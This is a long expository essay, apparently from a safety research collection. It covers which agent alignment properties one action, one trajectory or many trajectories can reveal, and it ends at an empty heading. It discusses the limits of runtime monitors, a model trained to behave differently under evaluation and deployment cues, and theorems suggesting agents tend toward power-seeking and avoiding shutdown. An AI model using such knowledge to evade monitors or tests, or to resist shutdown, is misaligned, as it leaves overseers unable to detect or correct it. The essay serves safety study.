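# Alignment properties that appear only across sequences of actions

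## Outputs, trajectories and policies

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system or an email account, which it uses one after another to carry out a task. Some of the properties that matter most for an agent's safety belong to its conduct over the whole task. An agent may gather more access than it needs, or make itself hard to stop, without any single message or command looking wrong. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have to work out how much of an agent's behaviour someone must see before judging it. The answer affects how developers write rules for agents, and how they train, test and supervise them.

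Suppose a manager asks an agent to tell a supplier how the installation of a new server is going. The agent opens the installation notes, which contain the server's password, and then emails the supplier. Opening the file is routine, and the manager asked for the email, but the two actions together may leak the password.

In a simpler version of this case, an agent reads a document and then sends an email. Whether this leaks anything depends on what the email says, though *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which gives the example, treats each action as safe and the sequence as a leak. An email that says only that the work will finish on Friday leaks nothing. But if tulip-44 is the password, the line "our reference is tulip-44" gives away access to the company's server, and a reader who never saw the notes would have no reason to object to it.

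### The loop of observing and acting

The vocabulary for describing such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its behaviour. The *state* of the world at any moment includes which files exist, what they contain and who reads the supplier's mailbox. The agent never sees the state directly. It receives an *observation*, such as the manager's request or the text of a file, and responds with an *action*, which may change the state and leads to the next observation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version for language models in which instructions, observations and actions are all in natural language and the state of the environment stays hidden. This kind of setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that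 the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

For the office agent, the loop might run like this:

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager's request | List the files in the project folder |
| 2 | The list of files | Open the installation notes |
| 3 | The notes, password included | Write a progress report |
| 4 | Confirmation that the report is saved | Email the report to the supplier |

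The whole table is a *trajectory*, the ordered record of everything the agent observed and did in one task or conversation. Other writers call it a trace or a transcript. An *output* is one response or tool call, such as the one in the bottom right-hand cell, taken without what came before or after it.

A trajectory doesn't record everything that happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

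*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides actions into text and tool calls. Text is for people or machines to interpret and leaves the external state unchanged, while tool calls fetch information or alter the environment. This distinction is convenient for training but less reliable for safety, since a false statement to a manager can change what the manager does next as surely as a deleted file can.

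The actions in a trajectory come from a *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each next action a after each history h, written π(a | h). The policy depends on the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that runs the loop, so Anthropic treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and that software together. The same policy can produce many trajectories from the same request. The probability of any one trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions under the policy and the probabilities of the observations that the environment returned.

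A *reward* is a number that scores behaviour during training, and the system learns to do more of whatever scores well. Developers often cannot write a formula for good behaviour, so they train a *reward model* on human or AI judgements to produce the score. A *monitor* is a program, model or person that reviews an agent's behaviour and can raise an alarm or stop it. A monitor on the company's email account might see only step 4, while one with access to the full log would also see the notes.

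### From single replies to long tasks

Chat models were developed with a much shorter training loop, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes. Hired raters ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model was trained on these rankings to give each response a single score. The language model was then trained to write responses that scored highly, and each episode ended after one response. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of training as a decision process with a *horizon*, or number of steps, of one. Its objective is the expected value of r(a), the score of that one response. An agent's objective is the expected sum of the rewards at every step of the trajectory, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less.

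The older method could take some history into account, because a prompt can contain the earlier turns of a conversation. However, nothing that happened after the response could change its score.

Testing followed the same pattern. Anthropic recalls that the main kind of test for earlier models was a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) cites HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests, as an example of safety research that still uses the single turn as its unit. This was a reasonable simplification for a chatbot, because a person read each reply and decided what, if anything, to do about it before it affected the world.

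An agent's actions take effect directly, and each one shapes what the agent observes next. People might not look at the result until the run ends, which could be days or weeks away for one internal model described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a shift in safety testing from checking whether a reply complies with an unsafe request to examining an agent's complete run in a simulated set of tools, where a check can follow the pattern of tool calls and the changes that build up in the environment.

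### Four kinds of conduct

The properties that come up most often in this connection have everyday counterparts.

*Power* is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from a given situation, and power-seeking is acting to gain or keep it. A club treasurer who takes charge of the keys, then the mailing list, then the only login to the bank account may help the club each time and still end up as the one member nobody can overrule.

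*Resource acquisition* means gaining more money, access, computing capacity or other resources than the task needs. For example, a plumber who is hired to fix a tap and copies the front-door key without being asked has gained access that the job doesn't need.

*Deference*, called corrigibility in the formal literature, means leaving people able to stop, correct or limit the system, and acting within the authority they have given it. A bookkeeper who prepares a payment and waits for the owner's signature is deferring, but someone who sees only one signed payment learns little about what the bookkeeper does when the owner is on holiday.

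*Deception* means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and a true statement can do this. For example, a used-car seller can say that a car has never failed an inspection, knowing that nobody ever inspected it.

### Harm that one step can show

Some dangerous behavior can be recognized from a single output or action. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful in themselves, and a filter that reads one output at a time is the right tool for catching them. A single step in a longer trajectory can also be enough to show a problem, as it would have been if the office agent had sent a stranger an email headed "server password". *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a computer's command line, therefore overstates the opposite case when it says that nobody can assess safety within a trajectory of many steps by looking at a single step.

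There are also long sequences that go wrong at one identifiable point. *StepGuard* (2026) relies on this when it instructs a judging model to read a full trajectory, decide whether the agent behaved safely and, if it did not, identify the first or primary unsafe step. That is a sensible request for many failures, and the answer helps whoever has to repair the system. A judge that had read the installation notes could also answer for the office agent, by naming the email at step 4. The treasurer's case is harder. A judge could name the bank login, but only because it came last. If she had collected the same three things in a different order, ending with the keys, the judge would name the keys instead.

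If we set aside the harmful outputs and the plainly bad steps, we are left with conduct like the treasurer's and emails like the one about tulip-44. These two also differ from each other.

### Missing history and insufficient history

People who write about agents tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a reviewer cannot judge an output without its history, a problem that can be fixed by showing the reviewer more of the record. The second is that even the full history is not enough for the reviewer to judge.

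The definition in *SAFETYDRIFT* is ambiguous between them. Dhodapkar and Pishori define "safety drift" as a sequence in which every action is safe given its "immediate context" while the trace as a whole violates a safety property. Whether the email qualifies depends on how much the immediate context includes. If it includes only the current step, the email qualifies, and the problem is missing history, since a reviewer who has seen the notes recognises the password when it is sent. If it includes everything the agent has seen and done so far, the email does not qualify, because the last action is itself unsafe in that context.

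Their remedy suits the first reading. They reduce the past to a running summary with three entries: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two entries can rise but never fall, so once the agent has read a password, the summary reflects that until the task ends. Combining credentials with an irreversible network request counts as a violation. With five levels for data, four for tools and three for reversibility, there are only 60 possible summaries, so connecting the email with the notes takes very little memory.

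Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier relies on the kind of tool used and cannot inspect what an email says, so it cannot tell a leak from a progress report. It would count the message about finishing on Friday as a violation, along with the one about tulip-44. This is a problem of missing information, which a more detailed log would fix but a longer one would not.

Insufficient history is another problem, and the InstructGPT team encountered it even with models that wrote single replies. They first asked raters to mark outputs that were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would later use the text. A toxic paragraph does damage in a customer-service chatbot but may be useful to someone building a filter for toxic language. Raters could not have distinguished these cases by studying everything up to the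 moment of writing, because the difference depended on what happened afterwards. The team turned to narrower questions that raters could answer from the text, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. A reviewer assessing an agent can wait to see the rest of the trajectory, but a monitor meant to prevent harm has to act before the harm occurs.

The other form was honesty. The team wrote that measuring it would require comparing what a model states with what it believes. They had no way to find out what it believed, so they measured whether its statements were true, and conceded that this captured only a small part of the matter. Suppose the office agent falsely tells the manager that the report contained nothing confidential. The agent may have failed to recognise tulip-44 as a password, or it may have recognised it and lied. The four rows of the table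 are equally consistent with both explanations. Any reasoning the agent wrote down would be further evidence, though a reviewer would have to decide how far to trust it.

A single trajectory is also too little evidence for judging a policy, because it is one draw from the many that the policy could produce. Anthropic runs each test task several times for this reason. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times running only about 42% of the time. Rare failures take more runs to detect. If the office agent sent out the password in one run out of fifty, twenty independent runs would still show no leak about two-thirds of the time, and it would take about 150 runs to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%. Even a complete and accurate log of one run would not reveal the failure rate. Computer scientists formally separate properties that can be checked on a single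 trajectory from those that can be checked only on a set of trajectories.

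## What one action, one trajectory or many trajectories can show

The theory that separates properties of one trajectory from properties of many comes from the study of ordinary programs. A program produces an execution trace when it runs, much as an agent produces a trajectory. A *trace property* is a rule that each trajectory obeys or breaks regardless of the others. Formally, the property is the set of trajectories that obey the rule, and a system satisfies it if every trajectory the system can produce is in that set.

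### Rules that one trajectory can break

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. They treat a trajectory t as a sequence of states t[0], t[1], t[2] and so on. A trajectory breaks the rule if some state t[i] is a file read and a later state t[j] is a network write. The property is the set of all trajectories with no such pair.

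The office agent opened the installation notes at step 2 and sent the email at step 4, so its trajectory breaks the rule with i = 2 and j = 4. If it had sent the email first and opened the notes afterwards, it would have complied.

Like Dhodapkar and Pishori's classifier, the rule also catches the harmless email about finishing on Friday. A better rule would forbid emails that reveal a password from the notes. This is still a trace property, because the notes and the email together determine whether a trajectory breaks it, but it is much harder to check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) draws this distinction for an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether the day's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap, or whether the assistant sent anything after the user revoked its access. But deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement,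 which will sometimes be wrong.

Developers can also write rules about particular tools. An example rule in *Soteria* (2026) allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking up that reservation.

Computer scientists sort trace properties by what it takes to prove a violation. A *safety property* rules out some bad event, and any violation can be proved from a finite beginning of the trajectory. Once the office agent has read the notes and sent the email, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A *liveness property* requires some good event to happen eventually. No finite beginning can prove a violation, because the trajectory could always go on to satisfy the property. If a server must eventually answer every request, a client who has waited a year still can't prove that the server broke the rule. Every trace property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For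 example, a delivery robot may be required to reach the loading bay (liveness) without hitting anyone (safety).

"Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't depend on how much harm a violation would do. A ban on semicolons in emails is a safety property, because one semicolon proves a violation. A rule that a hospital system must eventually alert a nurse when a patient stops breathing is a liveness property. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that safety requirements in industry often include reaching a required state or meeting a deadline. Adding a deadline can also change a rule's formal classification. "Alert a nurse within ten seconds" is a safety property, because ten seconds without an alert prove a violation.

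### Properties of a set of trajectories

Some requirements can't be expressed as a rule that each trajectory obeys by itself. A *hyperproperty* is a property of a set of trajectories. Formally, it is a set of sets of trajectories, where each inner set is the complete behaviour of a system that complies. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term and gave noninterference and mean response time as examples.

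*Noninterference* is a secrecy rule requiring that nothing high-clearance users do affects what low-clearance users observe. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, for every trajectory the system can produce, it must also be able to produce one that contains no input from high-clearance users and looks the same to low-clearance users.

Suppose a log shows that a general submitted a secret order and that a clerk's screen then displayed "printer busy". The clerk can tell from this message that the general is at work only if the printer would otherwise have been free. The log doesn't record what the screen would have displayed if the general had done nothing, so the same log could come from a system that satisfies noninterference or from one that violates it.

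Mean response time depends on the other trajectories in a simpler way. Suppose a company promises that its system will answer requests within one second on average over all runs, and we observe a run that averaged five seconds. If 99 other runs with the same number of requests averaged half a second, the overall mean is 0.545 seconds and the company has kept its promise. If the other runs averaged two seconds, it has broken it. A promise that the mean would stay within one second in *each* run would be a trace property, and the slow run alone would break it.

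Proving that a system violates these hyperproperties takes different amounts of evidence. Two trajectories can prove that a deterministic system violates noninterference if their inputs differ only in the secrets and a low-clearance user sees different results. No fixed number of slow runs can prove that the overall mean is too high, because enough fast ones could outweigh them.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that schedules meetings. The user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. Suppose she is free on Monday and Tuesday mornings, and busy on Wednesday with either an ordinary meeting or a confidential job interview. The agent offers Monday if Wednesday's appointment is the meeting and Tuesday if it is the interview. Each offer is true and names a slot she agreed to share, but a colleague who knows the pattern can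 work out from an offer of Tuesday that she has an interview.

In their notation, the rule says that for any two trajectories t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the request and other non-secret input, hi(t) is the private calendar, D selects the part of the calendar that the user agreed to share, and α(obs(t)) is the relevant content of what the assistant disclosed. The rule therefore requires the assistant to make the same offers whenever the request and the free slots are the same.

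A language model may pick a free slot at random, in which case two different offers prove nothing. We then have to compare probabilities, by testing whether the assistant is more likely to offer Tuesday when there is an interview than when there isn't. *PACE* (2026) notes that a finite sample can show that a violation of a rule about probabilities is very likely, but cannot prove it.

Removing some of a system's possible trajectories can break a hyperproperty, although it can never break a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Both values are always possible, so the program satisfies the rule that its *possible* outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret and breaks the rule, although it does nothing that it could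 not do before. The example also shows why checking only which outputs are possible is too weak a test for an agent that acts at random. If the original program chose each option a third of the time, its output would match the secret two-thirds of the time.

Besides secrecy, hyperproperties include robustness, the requirement that a disturbance should not make a system deviate strongly from its expected course (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). Testing robustness means comparing what happens with and without the disturbance.

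### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor usually watches one run as it happens. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that if such a monitor can only halt the program, it can enforce safety properties, in the formal sense, and nothing more.

The proof follows from three limits on the monitor. It observes only one execution, so it can enforce only rules that apply to each execution separately. It has no access to future actions, so it must stop a program that is about to break the rule, even if a later action might have corrected the violation. It can halt a program only after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable from a finite initial part of the execution. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

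The monitor needs two internal states to enforce the rule against sending messages after reading a file. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program opens a file. In that state, it halts the program before any message goes out.

Schneider also gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program.

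*VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor of this type for AI agents, with rules that cover the order and history of tool calls. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that runtime monitors offered guarantees for only one step or a short horizon, although Schneider's result permits rules that depend on everything the agent has done so far.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) later studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold actions back while the program runs as if they had happened, then release them once the sequence is complete. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it can enforce a rule that any program that acts must eventually run an audit, by holding back every action until the audit takes place.

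The method works for changes to a draft document but not for emails to a supplier. If the agent is waiting for a reply, the monitor has to let the email go out and can't recall it. Ray proves that a gate can again enforce only safety properties if it must decide before each irreversible action and leave every compliant run unchanged. For example, it can't enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. The limit holds even if the gate can replace one action with another.

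None of these monitors compares one trajectory with another. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges each trajectory separately and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of the calendar rule. The rule applies to pairs of trajectories, and every trajectory agrees with itself, so any single trajectory complies and any alarm about it would be false. A monitor could block all offers made after the assistant had read the reasons for the appointments, but this would block many harmless offers.

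This result depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. If the assistant had written "avoid Monday because of the interview" in its reasoning, that trajectory alone would be good evidence of a leak. Pandey and colleagues' theorem for randomised agents assumes that the monitor sees only the request, the shareable part of the calendar and the disclosure, not the assistant's reasoning.

### Six kinds of conduct

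The table below applies these distinctions to agents and shows whether each amount of evidence is enough to establish a violation. In the last column, "published" means that a source classifies the conduct, or something very close to it, in the same way. "Inferred" means that the classification is based on the definitions above and has no published source.

| Conduct | Action alone | Action with its history | Whole trajectory | Many trajectories | Basis |
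|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | Enough if the secret is obvious | Enough if the agent passes on the secret itself | Adds nothing to that | Needed if only the agent's choices reveal the secret | Published |
| Exceeding granted authority | Enough if the action is always forbidden | Enough if the history shows what people permitted | Adds nothing to that | Needed only to find out how often | Published |
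| Gathering resources little by little | Not enough | Enough if there is a fixed cap | Needed if the limit is what the task required | Needed if the gains build up across tasks | Partly inferred |
| Finishing what was promised | Not enough | Enough once a deadline has passed | Enough once the task has ended | Needed only to find out how often | Partly inferred |
| Behaving alike when tested and when deployed | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Needed, from both settings | Inferred |
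| Favouring one group on average | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Needed, from each group | Inferred |

Any violation of a formal safety property happens at a particular action, so an observer can detect it from that action and everything before it. The rest of the trajectory matters when the problem is something the agent failed to do, or when later events change the meaning of earlier ones.

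Leaks appear in several columns because information can escape in several ways. The action alone is enough to detect the leak in the email headed "server password", and the history is enough to detect the one in the line about tulip-44. Pandey and colleagues show that a monitor can follow labelled data through a single run, though with some false alarms. The scheduling assistant sent no secret data for a monitor to follow, so the pattern is visible only when runs are compared.

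Whether an action is authorized depends mostly on what happened before it. An email that is permissible before the user revokes access is a violation afterwards. Schneider classifies access control as a safety property, and Pandey and colleagues do the same for authority that one party delegates to another. However, the history must include what people permitted, which a log of tool calls may not record.

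Ray's cap on daily transfers is one clear case of a limit on resources. A monitor adds up the payments and blocks the one that would exceed the cap, even if every payment is small. Often nobody has set a cap, and someone has to judge whether the agent took more than the job needed. That judgement has to wait, because an agent that rents ten servers may have a good reason and may return nine of them an hour later.

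Gains can also accumulate over many tasks, even when each trajectory shows a trivial gain at most. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that Stein and colleagues looked for a related problem, abuse spread over many runs, by combining evidence from sets of 10 to 600 trajectories.

Finishing what was promised is a liveness property if there is no deadline, much like Clarkson and Schneider's requirement that every request eventually receive service. But real tasks end, and once the office agent has stopped working, its trajectory and the final state of the files show whether it wrote the report.

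The last row resembles mean response time. Suppose an agent screens applications for rented flats and rejects a woman from a minority group. She may have been unable to afford the rent. If the agent wrote that it rejected her because of her ethnicity, that would prove discrimination in her case, but it wouldn't show how the agent treats the two groups on average. Detecting a small difference might take thousands of applications.

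The requirement that an agent behave the same way in tests and in deployment has the same structure as noninterference, where the secret that must not affect the agent's behavior is whether it is being tested. Testers also have the difficulty that they control the tests but not deployment.

### Policies that differ only outside the test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that a finite test of behaviour cannot distinguish two policies that differ only outside the test. The argument has three assumptions:

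- The tester observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories, smaller than the set of histories that could occur.
- The agent's policy can depend on cues that go with testing, such as the wording of a system prompt.
- There are two policies that act identically on every history in the test and differently on some history outside it.

The probability of a test record, like that of any trajectory, is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The tester sends the same messages with the same probabilities to both agents, and both policies give the same probability to every response, given the history and the cues present in the test. Every possible test result is therefore equally likely under either policy. Running the same test a million times would not distinguish the policies, since it would only measure more precisely something they have in common.

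If two such policies exist, the conclusion follows almost immediately. It is harder to establish whether training produces agents like this. Santos-Grueiro offers two demonstrations.

In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into lava. The test layouts always had visible guardrails around the bridge, and the deployment layouts had them only half the time. One policy avoided lava everywhere, while another took a risky shortcut where guardrails were sparse. Across 100,000 runs of each policy, the first failed 0.009% of the time in the test and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. A tester who had removed some of the guardrails would have found the difference quickly.

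For the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print the label "refuse" when the system prompt contained an evaluation notice and "comply" when it contained a deployment notice. It made no mistakes on new requests when the notices kept their original wording. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the notices, the model printed the correct label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and only one of the correct labels was for a deployment case.

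Santos-Grueiro takes this result as an answer to people who expect training to favour simpler policies that behave the same everywhere. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to switch behaviour. But the training rewarded the switching directly, and the result depended on exact phrases, so it is weak evidence of how often such policies arise when nobody is trying to create them.

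The same paper sets a limit on how far behaviour can diverge. Let R be the setting, test or deployment, with each equally likely, and let Z be everything the agent can observe. I(Z;R) is their mutual information, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z;R)).

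If the agent's observations reveal nothing about the setting, I(Z;R) is zero and its behaviour cannot differ between settings. If they reveal only 0.005 nats, the probability of some action could still differ by up to ten percentage points, which would be more than enough for rare but serious sabotage. Long tasks increase this risk because the agent sees more. In a second paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro notes that weak cues may be enough for reliable switching when they add up over time.

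One reply is that real agents are finite. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider a deterministic agent with fixed limits on the length of its context, the size of the values in it and the running time of its tools. Such an agent has finitely many possible contexts, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier context and repeat itself. Simulating it for long enough therefore shows whether it ever runs a program from a given list of dangerous ones. With a bounded horizon, a tester could in principle cover every history, and the first of Santos-Grueiro's assumptions would fail.

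This reply is weak in practice because there can be so many contexts. If the context holds L entries and each is a whole number from 0 to B, a tester who can only query the agent may need (B + 1)^L + L − 1 queries. For twenty entries with two possible values each, that is 1,048,595. The proof uses an agent that passes through every possible context. If the tester skips even one, a dangerous agent could behave identically in all the others. The problem is still hard when the tester can read the agent's full description. Franco and Gershenson prove that this version is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient solution is known. These are worst-case results, and an agent with few tools and a short task may be much easier to check.

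Another reply is that testers can look inside the model. Two policies that produce the same actions may compute them differently, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that testers could then use the model's internal activations to tell them apart. In a related test in the second paper, Santos-Grueiro trained several models so that a probe, a small classifier that reads internal activations, would find it harder to tell whether the model was in a test or in deployment. This reduced the unwanted switching without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. However, in models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, the bad behaviour could disappear while the probe still detected the setting. A probe may also miss information that the model stores in a form the probe cannot read, so finding nothing is not conclusive.

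## Formal accounts of power and resources

An agent's power depends on what it could do, so a log of its actions is not enough to measure it. The club treasurer, for example, can overrule everyone else even if she never tries. A formal definition of power therefore has to cover options that the agent may never take in any trajectory.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from an agent that receives a goal at random and pursues it as well as possible. The power of a state is how well the agent would do from there, averaged over the goals it might receive:

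POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current state.
- R is a reward function. It gives every state a number and stands for one possible goal.
- E is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions.
- γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, so a γ close to 1 means a long horizon.
- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would earn from s.

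The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent is one step away from k final states and will stay forever in the one it enters. The rewards of these states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best policy is to enter the state with the highest reward, M, and collect M at every step from then on. The discounted total is γM + γ²M + ... = γM/(1 − γ), which the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of power reduces to M. Power is therefore the expected value of M. The chance that all k rewards fall below x is x^k, so the expected value is the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1).

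This gives a power of 0.5 for one final state, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. The lowest value is 0.5 rather than zero because even an agent with no choice gets an average reward of 0.5.

The definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the right numbers. Turner and colleagues' second version, for limited agents, uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example with five final states and uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, even though its environment stays the same. By the same reasoning, the same login gives more power to a more capable model.

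### Ranking single actions

An action counts as more power-seeking than another if the states it leads to have at least as much power on average. The definition can therefore rank single actions, but doing so requires a model of what each action makes possible later.

The text of an output doesn't contain that model. Suppose the office agent runs a command that creates an administrator account. The same command could create an almost useless account on a test machine that the company will wipe tonight, or one on the payroll server that lets the agent read salaries, change payments and lock other people out.

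Recording more runs doesn't solve this problem, because the formula depends on what the agent could do with many other goals, and the runs show only what it does with its present goal. But a company can learn a lot about an agent's power without recording any runs, by listing what the agent's accounts allow it to do.

The formula also counts what the agent could easily obtain. Suppose the agent can take a key from a hook, or put it back, in one step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its power with the key and without it differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. An agent that can take the key in one step therefore already has nearly all the power that holding it would give. A low score for taking the key may mean that the agent already had too much access.

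### Small gains that add up

Suppose an agent can choose among nine final states, and at each step a colleague unexpectedly gives it access to one more. The gains have to be unexpected, because power already includes any that the model foresees. Going from k options to k + 1 raises power by

(k + 1)/(k + 2) − k/(k + 1) = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The tenth option raises the agent's power from 0.90 by 1/110, or about 0.009, and each later option adds less, so an alarm that goes off when a single step adds 0.01 will never sound. Yet the agent's power reaches 0.99 by the time it has 99 options, and the total gain approaches 0.10 as more are added. A monitor with the same threshold that compared each state with the starting point would raise the alarm at the eleventh option, when the total gain reaches 0.017.

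The gain of 0.10 is small because rewards are uniform, so an agent with nine options can already expect 90% of the highest possible reward. Accumulation matters most for agents whose goals are hard to satisfy. Suppose each final state has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. Power with k options is then 1 − 0.99^k. The second option adds 0.0099 and later ones add less, so the same alarm never goes off, even though power rises from 0.01 with one option to 0.63 with a hundred.

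A running total solves the arithmetic problem, as it does for Ray's cap on daily transfers. But transfers are counted in euros or dollars, while nobody can calculate exactly how much power an agent in a real office has.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues prove that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions under certain conditions. For example, suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or a room that leads to two other final states. The three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and there are no rewards along the way. Shutdown has the reward of 3 in two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, the agent does better by entering the room.

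The general theorem compares two actions, a and b, and has two main conditions:

- The options after a contain a copy of the options after b. In other words, swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern of future visits available after b into one available after a.
- The agent can reach the states that follow a or b only by choosing one of these two actions now.

Under these conditions, a is optimal for at least as many reward functions as b, in the sense that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of redistributing its rewards among the states favour a as favour b. The proof is that swapping the labels turns every redistribution that favours b into one that favours a, and no two produce the same one. If the agent also cannot return to its current state after choosing b, then a tends to seek more power than b too.

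"Tend to" therefore refers to a count of redistributed rewards, not the probability that a developer will build a power-seeking agent.

Few environments have exact copies of this kind. A second theorem needs less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares the states and loops an agent could stay in. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can reach only the final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

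Whether an agent prefers states that lead to many others depends on its horizon. If the discount factor γ is zero, only the next state's reward counts, and when rewards are independent and identically distributed, the agent has no reason to prefer such states.

Seeking power isn't always optimal, even over a long horizon. In one small environment from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal only a third of the time, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. They also present the accumulation of resources at other agents' expense as a conjecture, not a theorem. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely, so they don't cover the office agent, which is not optimal and sees only part of its environment.

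### Trained agents and random goals

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removes some of these restrictions. It considers decision procedures that range from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. The important condition is that the procedure be "retargetable", meaning that changing its goal or another setting can redirect it towards different outcomes. Imperfect agents can meet this condition, so the argument can still apply to trained agents even though they are not optimal.

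A more serious problem is that developers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a man who can help an old lady cross the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning his values would favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

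Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply that many goals are consistent with an agent's training. For example, an agent trained on the game CoinRun receives a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both consistent with that training. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals consistent with an agent's training the training-compatible goal set.

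The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue. None of the states it can reach from this situation, including shutdown, appeared in training, so any redistribution of rewards among them still fits the training. Suppose the agent could continue to any of n states that it can revisit indefinitely. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the n states produces a goal under which the agent continues. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

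Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from those compatible with the training data, the states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and no training state is reachable from the new situation. The original objection was to this kind of random choice, though here the choice is among fewer goals. The last assumption is also demanding. An agent that learned to protect passwords at one company has probably learned something relevant to the next, even if it has never seen that company's files, though experiments are needed to show how much carries over.

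Thorstad also questions the counting of states by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, so the number of states in a model tells us little about what the agent will prefer. The objection shows that the theorems depend on how the modeller divides the world into states, but it doesn't show that real agents will accept shutdown.

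### Useful resources and reasons to pursue them

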